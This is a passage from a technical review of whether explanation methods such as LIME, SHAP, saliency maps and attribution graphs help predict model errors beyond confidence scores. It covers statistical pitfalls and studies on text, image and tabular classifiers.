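Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds and uses each in turn as the test set. The results from different folds are not independent because their training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found that 204 of 210 studies in leading journals had ignored this dependence. In their simulations, common paired tests found a difference between equally good models about 19% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%. On one dataset, the rates for DeLong's test were similar, at 21% and 77%. Zeng,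 Li and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half to obtain pairs of independent results. Holding out a single test set also avoids the problem, but leaves fewer cases for training.

### Shuffling explanations at the same confidence

A permutation test estimates chance variation without a formula. The researcher shuffles the explanations among predictions with the same confidence score, recomputes the gain, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling preserves any link between explanations and confidence, and breaks only the link between explanations and errors at a given confidence. In the worked example, about one shuffle in 300 produces a gap in accuracy as large as the observed 20 percentage points.

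*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test and shows that it is valid when the variable held fixed has discrete values that repeat. Agreement over eight attempts qualifies because it has at most eight possible values. Softmax probabilities almost never repeat exactly, so a researcher would have to shuffle within bins of similar values. An explanation that restates the score could then look informative again.

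*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) avoids bins by making some shuffles more likely than others. An explanation typical of high-confidence predictions would mostly move to other high-confidence predictions. The test requires an estimate of how explanations are distributed at each confidence score, and the paper proves a limit on the extra false positives that errors in this estimate can cause. Estimating that distribution is feasible for a single number, such as the length of a reasoning trace, but very hard for the full text.

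When the confidence score is continuous, researchers have to make some assumption, for example that accuracy changes smoothly with the score. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that if a test keeps false positives at 5% for every possible continuous distribution, its chance of detecting a real relationship is never above 5%.

### Direct estimates of mutual information

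Other methods estimate mutual information without comparing two error predictors. Zhu and Rudzicz used one called InfoNCE to measure how much explanations reveal about the input. A scoring function is used to pick the explanation that belongs to each input from a batch of N inputs and N explanations. The estimate is log N minus the function's log loss. It is a lower bound on the mutual information and can't exceed log N, however informative the explanations are.

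Zhu and Rudzicz measured how much information explanations contain about the label, using usable information with an empty baseline. Their data were pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. To generate the explanations, they gave ChatGPT each pair with its label and asked it to continue after "because". Since ChatGPT was given the label, its explanations will naturally help predict it. The study does not estimate the extra information, because it measured information about the label rather than about a model's correctness and had no confidence baseline.

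Adding a baseline to such methods isn't simple. By the chain rule, I(T; Z | S) equals the information about T in S and Z together minus the information about T in S alone. If a method gives only a lower bound for each term, the difference between those bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on I(T; Z | S). Since T has just two values, training two error predictors is usually easier.

Direct estimation is more useful for individual cases. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* describes a network that learns to predict how much the log loss will fall if a new feature becomes available. With ideal training, the network outputs the conditional mutual information for that case. Applied to explanations, such a network could identify the predictions whose explanations are worth the time to read.

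### Controls

A gain over the confidence score does not show which property of the explanation produced it. For example, an attribution map for a text also shows which words the text contains, and some words may occur more often in harder texts. This can be controlled for by giving both error predictors the same input features, as Ye and Durrett did, so that only the attributions differ.

This control makes the result depend more on the kind of predictor. The gain is zero for an ideal predictor that has the whole input, so it should shrink as predictors get better at using the input directly. A gain of zero for a powerful neural network therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for people.

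Shuffled explanations are a second kind of control. Adding dozens of inputs to an error predictor changes how it trains, even if they are all noise. Retraining the predictor with explanations shuffled among cases with similar confidence scores shows how much the added inputs improve or worsen its predictions when the explanations no longer match their cases.

Experiments with people need a similar control. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps, which highlight the words with high attributions, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals, 7 to 13 points and 3 to 10, overlap. Much of the benefit may thus have come from seeing any highlighting at all. (This study had no confidence baseline, and its target was whether the review was fake.)

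Residualising is a way to remove the influence of a nuisance variable, such as the length of a reasoning trace. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the explanation's feature from the nuisance variable, then keeps only the part of the feature that the regression doesn't predict. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, did this for the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 500 maths problems. The raw count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After residualising on length, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Longer traces contain more hedges, so the raw count had predicted correctness by acting as a measure of length. Neither AUROC was compared with a confidence baseline, so these results don't show whether hedging or length adds information beyond a confidence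 score.

Linear regression may not fully remove the effect of a nuisance variable such as length if the real relationship is curved. Including length in both error predictors is safer because they can learn the curve. Either step makes sense only when the claim is about something other than length. If the question is whether reasoning traces help at all, length is part of the explanation, and removing it would hide a real benefit.

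### Repeated attempts and many comparisons

Studies of language models often collect several answers to each question, and those answers are not independent. Althoubi's 74,944 answers came from eight models that each attempted 1,171 problems eight times. If a model's eight attempts at a problem were always all right or all wrong, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

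Althoubi therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each problem drawn, and recomputes the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. Attempts at the same problem should also stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Otherwise, an error predictor can learn to recognise the problem and will seem to have learned something from the explanation.

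Testing many explanations, models and datasets produces some significant results by luck. Althoubi tested whether weighting answers by confidence beats a simple majority vote in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. Five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Any of those five, reported alone, would have looked like a success. Althoubi applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of 280 p-values to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002, before any result counts as significant. The smallest was 0.016, so none did. These tests measured voting accuracy, not extra information, but searching through many features of an explanation carries the same risk.

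### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model sometimes guesses the right answer by luck. Nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from a wrong one, so even the best confidence score and explanation can't reach an AUROC of 1.

Althoubi derives the ceiling for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy, g the chance of guessing right, and K the share of questions it knows. Since a = K + (1 − K)g,

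K = (a − g)/(1 − g)

A share K/a of the right answers come from knowledge, and a perfect signal would rank all of these above every wrong answer. The other right answers are lucky guesses, which can only tie with the wrong ones and so count one half. The ceiling is therefore

K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the questions right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. With a = 0.386 and g = 0.25, K is 0.181. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 18 without guessing and guess on the other 82, getting 20 or 21 of those right. Lucky guesses would make up 53% of its right answers, so the AUROC ceiling is 0.735 rather than 1. The model's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, almost halfway from chance (0.5) to the ceiling. Under these assumptions, no explanation could raise it by more than 0.13.

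Under the same assumptions, the confidence score and the explanation together can provide at most 0.30 bits of information about whether an answer is correct. At 38.6% accuracy, the uncertainty about correctness is 0.96 bits, and someone who could tell exactly which questions the model knew would still have 0.66 bits of uncertainty.

In Althoubi's study, all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark stayed at least 0.094 below their ceilings. Althoubi notes that the ceiling would be lower for a model with partial knowledge, such as one that can rule out two options. Systematic misconceptions would raise the ceiling, because a model that always confuses minutes with hours does worse than chance on the affected questions. If the model's explanation shows the confusion, a checker could use it to identify those errors and exceed the calculated ceiling. The ceiling also doesn't apply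 to a checker who can work out the answer independently.

### From bits to decisions

The payoff-based measure that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025 can convert the outputs of the same two error predictors into a gain for a person whose payoffs are known. For each test case, it finds the action with the best expected payoff according to each predictor, then uses the true outcome to calculate what the payoff of each action would have been. The gain is the average difference between the two payoffs. In the worked example, if accepting a wrong answer loses 1 and checking any answer loses 0.25, this is the gain of 0.025 per prediction found earlier. The method treats the predictors' outputs as true probabilities, so Guo and colleagues advise researchers to cross-validate the predictors and check their calibration before relying on the result.

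## Do word attributions help predict the errors of text models?

Word attributions can help predict a text model's errors, but in the most direct test so far they helped a lot only on passages containing text inserted to mislead the model. Ye and Durrett seem to have been the first to isolate the effect of attributions for text models, by comparing error predictors with and without them.

### From attributions to an error predictor

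Ye and Durrett tested RoBERTa, a language model, after training it to answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage. The training data came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. On new SQuAD questions the model's F1 was 92.2 out of 100. (F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, so a partly right answer earns some credit.)

They then ran the model on three unfamiliar datasets. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with web snippets, HotpotQA contains many questions that require several steps of reasoning, and SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. The model's F1 fell to between 62 and 68.

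LIME and SHAP produce one score per word, so a long passage has more scores than a short one, and an error predictor needs the same list of inputs every time. Ye and Durrett solved this by labelling each word with its segment (question, passage or answer) and its part of speech. For each label v, they added up the attributions φ of the words that carry it:

F(v) = Σ φ_i, over all words i with label v

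Suppose the question is "Which river flows through Vienna?" and the attributions of its five words are 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30. They sum to 0.48 for the whole question and 0.30 for its proper nouns. With three segments and 25 parts of speech in each, each prediction has 3 + 3 × 25 = 78 sums.

The error predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Ye and Durrett trained it on 500 of the model's predictions on the new dataset. They repeated this with 20 random choices of training examples and averaged the results.

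### Four sets of inputs

The simplest baseline ranks answers by their top softmax probability. A stronger one, from Kamath, Jia and Liang's *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), is a random forest with seven inputs: the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. Ye and Durrett's control adds the 78 word labels without attributions, which describe the words in the text but not how much each one mattered to the model. The full version adds the 78 attribution sums to the control.

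Ye and Durrett also tried two yes-or-no tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC, it judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. For both, they used a RoBERTa model trained on the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second baseline for these tasks used the probabilities of the possible labels but not lengths.

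For the first three datasets, the table gives the area under the coverage-F1 curve, which is the average F1 over all levels of coverage when the system answers the cases ranked most reliable first. For QNLI and MRPC, it gives the AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Inputs to the ranking | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
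| Several probabilities (and lengths) | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| The same plus word labels | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| The same plus SHAP sums | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| The same plus LIME sums | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Gain from LIME over word labels | 6.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Some gains differ by 0.1 from the rows above them because of rounding. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on every dataset. Across the 20 repetitions, the standard deviation of LIME's gain was 1.4 points on SQuAD-Adv, 0.2 on TriviaQA and 0.4 on HotpotQA, so the gains on these question-answering datasets are unlikely to be due to the chance of one split. On QNLI, LIME's gain was 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and SHAP's gain was zero.

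For a system that answers only the most reliable quarter of SQuAD-Adv questions, attributions raised F1 from 82.9 to 92.3, about what the model achieves on ordinary SQuAD. On TriviaQA, attributions raised F1 from 84.2 to 85.4.

The seven inputs from Kamath and colleagues show that simple facts about the input can also add useful information to confidence scores. Their test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Among answers with a top probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the unfamiliar data, a clear case of grouping loss. Passage lengths differ between datasets, so they help identify which dataset a question came from. With all seven inputs, the system could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 51.7% without passage length and 48.2% with the top probability alone. The advantage nearly disappeared when all the questions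 came from one source. That fits Ye and Durrett's results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the seven inputs changed the score by −0.1 and 1.1 points.

A poorly trained control can also exaggerate the gain from attributions, and 500 examples is not many for a forest with 85 inputs. With only 100 training examples, both forests without attributions did worse than the raw top probability on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The LIME forest beat the control by 1.1 and 1.6 points, but it beat the raw probability by only 0.5 and 0.8. With 500 examples, it beat the raw probability by 2.0 and 2.5 points, so the gain at that size doesn't depend on a weak control.

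### Why the planted sentence matters

The sentence added to each SQuAD-Adv passage contains a false answer and shares many words with the question, but it typically has the wrong names. A model that matches the ordinary words and neglects the names can therefore pick the false answer with high confidence. The top probability barely helped predict errors here, with an F1 of 72.4 for the most confident quarter of answers and 68.0 for all of them.

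On SQuAD-Adv, the forest's most important input was the sum of attributions for proper nouns in the question, which can show whether those names influenced the answer. The word labels can't replace that sum, because the question contains the same names whether or not the model used them. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the top probability was the most important input. Errors there probably have many different causes, and no single sum reveals most of them.

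### Predicting correctness on a two-class task

When a task has only two possible answers, you can work out the true answer from the model's answer and whether it is right. If the model answers "yes" and is wrong, the true answer must be "no". Predicting whether the model is right is therefore the same problem as solving the task.

On QNLI, the original model was right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. The forest with word labels predicted whether the model was right with 74.0% accuracy, and adding LIME raised this to 75.0%. The forest's inputs included how many nouns the question and the sentence had in common, which is evidence about the correct answer whatever the model answered, so the forest was in effect a new QNLI classifier. Training RoBERTa directly on the same 500 examples gave 81.2%. On MRPC, the LIME forest reached 73.6% and direct training reached 79.8%. The gains on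 these two tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether attributions help predict the errors of a competent model.

### What carries over to new data

Ye and Durrett also trained each forest on one dataset and tested it on another. A LIME forest trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 75.0 for the control and 75.7 for the top probability. One trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 76.9 and 76.7. Some of what the LIME forests learned about attributions therefore holds for both datasets, although they beat the seven-input forests by only 0.3 and 0.9 points.

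The LIME forest trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, more than four points below the score from the top probability. It had learned a rule about planted sentences, and applying that rule to other data made the ranking worse.

The result was more encouraging when Ye and Durrett trained forests on a mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA and tested them on a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv. The LIME forest scored 90.9, compared with 85.3 for the control and 85.0 for the top probability, even though its training data contained no examples with planted sentences. It may have learned from the ordinary SQuAD examples what attributions look like when the model handles such passages properly.

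### The explanation or the extra queries?

To compute attributions for one question, Ye and Durrett ran the model on 2,048 copies of the input with different words masked, or about 512 copies for the yes-or-no tasks. The control needed only one run. Some of the gain could therefore come from having many more model outputs, even without turning them into an explanation.

Kamath and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. They ran their model 30 times per question, each time with a random part of the network switched off (dropout), and averaged the probabilities of the chosen answer. Using this average, which contains no information about which words mattered, raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 57.5%, slightly above what their seven-input forest achieved with a single run.

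A fair control would give the forest the average and spread of the answer's probability over the same 2,048 masked copies, without revealing which words were masked in each. Ye and Durrett did not include one. With this control, the large gain on SQuAD-Adv would probably remain, since the most useful input there concerned a particular kind of word, but the gains of one or two points on TriviaQA and HotpotQA might disappear.

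LIME and SHAP compute attributions from the model's outputs on masked text. Their advantage over using those outputs directly is that they reduce thousands of numbers to a few dozen, which a forest can learn from with 500 examples.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied LIME and SHAP to models that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and write no text, which makes hundreds of queries per input practical. The paper also describes how attributions based on probabilities can understate the evidence when a model is confident. If two clues support the same answer, removing one might lower the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both clues get small attributions. This could hide useful differences among confident predictions, where a confidence score gives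 the least warning of an error. Computing SHAP on the log-odds avoids this problem, but Delaunay found no consistent benefit on natural text. The study tested whether the attributions were faithful and plausible, but not whether they predict errors.

### Using attributions to train or choose a model

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, put attributions to work during training, so that the finished model's confidence score already reflects them. Their method, CME, compares pairs of training examples in which the model gets one wrong and the other right. For each example it computes

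t = (size of the attributions) × (confidence)

and adds a penalty of max(0, t_wrong − t_right)². The model thus learns to avoid strong attributions and high confidence on examples it gets wrong. The attributions come from the model's attention weights, scaled by gradients, and not from LIME or SHAP.

For BERT, an older language model, CME lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.54 to 1.11 percentage points on familiar sentence pairs. On an unfamiliar set of paraphrases from Twitter, the gap fell only from 8.51 to 7.77. After Li and colleagues also rescaled the outputs with a single constant, the Twitter gap was 1.59 with CME and 7.15 without it. A version of the penalty that used confidence alone generally gave larger gaps, so the attributions contributed to the improvement. But these figures measure calibration, not ranking, and don't show how much attributions would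 add for someone who already has the confidence score.

Attributions can also help choose between models. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which of two models would do better on a new dataset, given ten labelled examples, in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They measured how much each model relied on a known shortcut, such as assuming that a sentence implies any string of words it contains. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" implies "The manager knew the athlete". A model with high attributions on the shared words is probably using the shortcut and should do worse on data designed to make the shortcut fail.

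Comparing the models' accuracy on the ten examples, the obvious baseline, picked the better model 88.7%, 90.6% and 81.6% of the time on three test sets. The best attribution measure for each set reached 91.4%, 91.3% and 87.1%, but the researchers had designed those measures with the shortcuts in mind. Three general-purpose measures reached only 50% to 75%. Average confidence performed very poorly. On one test set it picked the better model 9.2% of the time, because the worse model was usually more confident.

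When the models had different architectures, attribution measures became erratic. One measure was right in 0% of trials for one pair of models and 99.6% for another. Singhal and colleagues ranked whole models and did not combine attributions with confidence, so their results do not show whether attributions help identify individual errors.

### Attributions in language models that generate text

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) tested attributions on six models that write free-form answers. They used Integrated Gradients, which computes a word's attribution by adding up the output's sensitivity to that word as the input changes gradually from blank to complete. They hypothesized that attributions concentrate on a few key words when a model has learned the answer and spread widely when it hasn't.

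Error predictors trained on the attributions had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.68 on individual datasets, and most were close to or below 0.5. Predictors trained on the softmax probabilities had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.72. A predictor that combined attributions, probabilities and two kinds of internal values did no better than predictors with one kind of input.

This is weaker evidence against attributions than it looks. For the larger models, the combined predictor reached 0.53 to 0.75, while one of its four inputs alone reached 0.64 to 0.82. Such a large drop suggests that the combined predictor was poorly trained, and Snyder and colleagues suggest that its mixed architecture may need special treatment. The attributions also explained only the first token of each response, which was a line break in 96% of cases. Each word's importance for producing a line break may have little to do with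 the answer that follows, although preliminary tests that covered all the tokens gave no meaningful improvement.

*DioR* (2025), a system for deciding when a language model should look up information, similarly uses how widely Integrated Gradients attributions are spread to judge, before the model starts writing, whether it can answer a question. In Snyder and colleagues' data, the relationship between spread and errors changed direction with the type of question. Attributions were slightly more spread out for wrong answers on general trivia, but less spread out for wrong answers on questions about single topics such as capitals.

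*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether attributions add information beyond confidence scores. The study recorded the attention weights that Llama-2 models gave to the key words of a question, such as a basketball player's name, and fitted logistic regressions to predict errors from these weights, the confidence score, or both. Attention weights assign importance to words, as attributions do, but they are not strictly attributions because they record where information flows rather than how much it changes the output.

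For the smallest model, adding attention to confidence helped most where confidence alone predicted errors poorly. On people's citizenship, it raised the AUROC from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.76, while on players' birth years the AUROC stayed at 0.82. Part of attention's value may come from the question itself, because attention to a player's name also predicted how famous the player was, and the models knew more about famous players. A control using features of the question would be needed to separate this effect from what attention itself adds.

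Some features can predict errors well without attributions. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model finds the words of its input. For larger models, surprisal in the phrase most open to misreading often predicted errors better than surprisal averaged over the sentence. A new test of attributions should therefore include surprisal in its baseline.

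More recent studies use attribution graphs, which trace how input words and features inside the network influence one another and the output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning and trained a classifier on these graphs to spot wrong steps. On arithmetic, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the top probability and 0.76 for the best baseline. On school maths problems, it was 0.70, compared with 0.55 and 0.63.

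The classifier's inputs included two confidence measures, the final probability and entropy, as well as the graph. Each confidence baseline was a single raw score, so some of the classifier's lead could come from being trained on several scores together. Even with the graphs, the classifier had to flag 80% of the right steps in the school problems to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The patterns that indicated errors also differed from task to task, and Ye and Durrett's forests similarly failed to carry over from SQuAD-Adv. Zhao and colleagues consider the method to require too much computation for routine checking.

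*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when models answer from retrieved documents, right answers tend to have deep, well-connected attribution graphs, while unfaithful ones have fragmented graphs. Its detector uses only the structure of the graph, so its success would not show what the graph adds to a confidence score.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines whether attributions reveal the fault in answers already known to be wrong. Word attributions alone revealed it in most cases on tests of instruction following, agent tasks and coding. On competition-style maths, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even with attribution graphs. The study had no matching set of right answers, so these results don't show how often the same warning signs would appear in those.

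## Do attributions flag mistakes by image and tabular classifiers?

Explanations of an image classifier's predictions often look different when the classifier is wrong, but researchers have rarely measured how much of that difference the confidence score doesn't already capture. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for tabular data, where each case is a row of named values such as age or income.

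Two recent studies looked at heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks classified brain scans. When a network confidently and correctly identified a tumour, the heatmap highlighted the lesion. When it was wrong, the highlighted areas tended to be scattered across the image or outside the lesion. These scans also had high predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers. The system already used entropy to decide which scans to set aside, so the heatmaps may have only repeated information in the confidence score.

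The results were different for *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which identifies tree species from photographs of bark. In misclassified images, the heatmaps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark, so their location did not indicate an error. The probabilities were more useful. Across 88 errors, the model gave the wrong species an average probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20, and its second choice was right about three quarters of the time.

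### Masking the pixels that matter most

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, turned attributions into a confidence score of their own. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the attribution A_j of each pixel and divide it by the pixel's value x_j.
2. Make many copies of the image and black out pixels at random, choosing each with a probability proportional to |A_j/x_j|.
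3. Run the classifier on the copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label.

The method divides each attribution by the pixel's value because a bright pixel can have a large attribution just by being bright. In a linear model, a pixel with weight w_j has an attribution of w_j x_j relative to a black image. Dividing by x_j leaves w_j, which is how strongly the output responds to a change in that pixel. Jha and colleagues argue that this holds approximately for neural networks too. Pixels with low ratios hardly affect the output, so blacking them out would waste most of the runs on copies that keep their label.

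The method relies on the observation that a small group of pixels with high attributions often causes a misleading image's wrong label. In one example, the classifier still recognised a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, after Jha and colleagues masked the pixels with the highest attributions. They then added a patch designed to make the classifier predict "banana". Masking the highest-attribution pixels in the patched photograph changed the prediction back to "yawl" in many copies.

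They also tested a classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) on pictures of clothing and letters. The score was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, but for only 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. Since the classifier can only answer with a digit, all its answers to the other pictures are wrong. So the test shows the score can detect unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than detecting an ordinary mistake such as reading a badly written 4 as a 9. The misleading evidence in a badly written digit may be spread over the whole shape, and the softmax probability would probably be low as well.

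In the NeurIPS reviews (2019), a referee asked Jha and colleagues for the AUROC on misclassified examples and a comparison with calibrated probabilities. They added the comparison. The referee replied that the calibrated probabilities also fell on unfamiliar data, that it was unclear which score was better, and that combining them might work better than calibration alone. The published paper compares the two scores on rotated digits but has no combined model, so it doesn't show what the attributions add to confidence scores.

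The same referee objected to using a black image as the reference point, because black pixels then always have an attribution of zero. Blacking them out also changes nothing, so the method can't test whether adding a white stroke would turn a 3 into an 8, although missing strokes are a plausible cause of errors on digits. The score needs many runs of the classifier, so a fair control would black out the same number of pixels, chosen without the attributions, to show how much of the benefit comes from the extra runs.

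### Counting the pixels that fix a prediction

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used explanations that come with a mathematical guarantee. Each explanation is a set of pixels, and as long as those pixels keep their values, no combination of small changes to the other pixels can alter the predicted label. "Small" meant up to 5% for digits and 1% for GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs. The set is also minimal, so removing any pixel from it would break the guarantee.

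To find such a set, the program goes through the pixels in groups, starting with those that seem to matter least. It uses an automated prover to check whether the label could change if the next group varied together with all the pixels already released. If the label could not change, the program releases that group too. If it could, the program splits the group and tries again, until it reaches single pixels that have to stay fixed.

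A less secure prediction needs a larger explanation, because more pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the same answer. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and small changes to three pixels can lower the score by at most 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. If the score is 0.5, the first two pixels can both change without lowering it past 0.1, so the explanation contains only the third. If the score is 0.2, only the first pixel can change, so the explanation contains the other two.

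In this example, the size of the explanation gives no information beyond the confidence score. Each pixel has the same effect in every image, so both size and confidence depend only on the classifier's score. In a neural network, a pixel's effect varies from image to image, and two predictions with the same confidence can have explanations of different sizes. Size could therefore help predict errors when confidence is equal, but only data can show whether the predictions with larger explanations are wrong more often.

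When Wu and colleagues did not hold confidence fixed, they found that explanations were much larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. In a small digit-recognition network with 94% accuracy, explanations averaged 399 of the 784 pixels for wrong predictions and 177 for correct ones. But on digits altered to fool a network, explanations for correct predictions averaged 466 pixels. A size cut-off chosen on ordinary digits would therefore flag many correct predictions on altered ones.

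To test whether explanation size signals errors, Wu and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for each dataset. They plotted one ROC curve for explanation size and another for the top softmax probability (AUROC is the area under such a curve), and described size as "competitive". They then trained several kinds of error predictor on both numbers, using 700 predictions for training and 300 for testing. A support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between right and wrong cases, reached 83% accuracy on digits and 75% on traffic signs. A nearest-neighbour method reached 82% and 73%.

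These models combine confidence with explanation size, but Wu and colleagues report no error predictor trained on confidence alone. Such a predictor might have reached 83% accuracy, or only 70%. With 300 test cases, each accuracy also has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, so a small gain would have been hard to detect.

The balanced data also make 83% accuracy look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose the digit network makes 1,000 predictions and 60 are wrong. If the error predictor is right 83% of the time for both correct and incorrect predictions, it catches about 50 of the errors but also flags about 160 correct predictions, so only about a quarter of the predictions it flags are wrong. Explanations of this kind are also slow to compute. Wu and colleagues tested two networks on each dataset, all far smaller than those in common use. Their fastest method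 took an average of 28 and 42 seconds on the two digit networks, and about two and a half and four minutes on the two traffic-sign networks.

### Learning from the whole heatmap

An error predictor can also take the heatmap itself as input. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this on PilotNet, a network that chooses a steering angle from a camera image. They computed a saliency map (a heatmap) for each frame and trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map. For comparison, they trained another network to predict the error from the camera image.

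A steering error of more than five degrees counted as unsafe. On gentle bends, with steering angles up to 30 degrees, the predictor that used saliency maps caught 42% of unsafe frames, compared with 18% for the one that used camera images. Between 30 and 60 degrees the figures were 56% and 51%, and on sharper turns both caught 68%.

The camera images are a useful baseline because they show that the maps did more than reveal what kind of road was ahead. But PilotNet outputs an angle and has no softmax layer, so the study has no confidence baseline and can't show what explanations add to confidence. Mohseni and colleagues also didn't train a predictor on the images and maps together. Their comparison leaves out false alarms, and a predictor that raises more alarms will catch more errors even if it is no better at telling safe frames from unsafe ones. They deliberately trained PilotNet weakly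 to get enough errors, and a better-trained version might fail in other ways.

### What softmax discards

Some apparent gains from explanations may come from comparing them with a confidence score that discards useful information. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a network's raw outputs, called logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 9 give a top probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 3 and 0. If low logits indicate that the network hasn't found the patterns it learned in training, the second prediction deserves less trust, but the softmax probability doesn't reflect this.

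In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) tested this idea with Introspection-Net, a small network that predicts from another network's logits whether that network's answer is right. They tried it on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. To get enough ordinary errors, they covered part of each image with a black square and kept the images that the classifier then got wrong. The other wrong answers came from attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool the network, and from images that belonged to none of the classes. The table gives AUROCs.

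| Source of the wrong answers | Digits: top softmax probability | Digits: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: top softmax probability | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly covered images | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.676 | 0.698 |
| BIM attack | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.937 | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.991 |

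On partly covered images, the logits raised the AUROC by only 0.015 and 0.022. The gains on most attacks and unfamiliar images were far larger, but Introspection-Net had trained on 700 examples of each kind, while the softmax baseline had no training. An AUROC of 0.144 means the fooled network was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. An error predictor trained on the softmax probability could have learned to treat very high values as a sign of error, so the logits may not account for the whole difference. On CIFAR-10, softmax detected the DeepFool attack better than Introspection-Net did.

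The logits matter for studies of attributions because many attribution methods explain a logit. The attributions that Jha and colleagues used add up to the difference between the image's logit and that of a black image. An error predictor that receives all the attributions can therefore add them to recover the logit, up to a constant. It could then beat softmax confidence without using any information about which pixels mattered. In a fair test, both error predictors would receive the logits. This takes no extra work if the researcher has access to the network, and it would rule out one explanation for gains of a point or two like those Ye and Durrett found on ordinary text.

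Another addition that takes little compute is the margin, the gap between the top two classes. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) compares it with softmax confidence and with a new score, GradTrust, on 14 networks and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. GradTrust is based on how the weights in the last layer would have to change for the network to favour other likely labels. It uses gradients, as many attribution methods do, but it doesn't assign importance to pixels.

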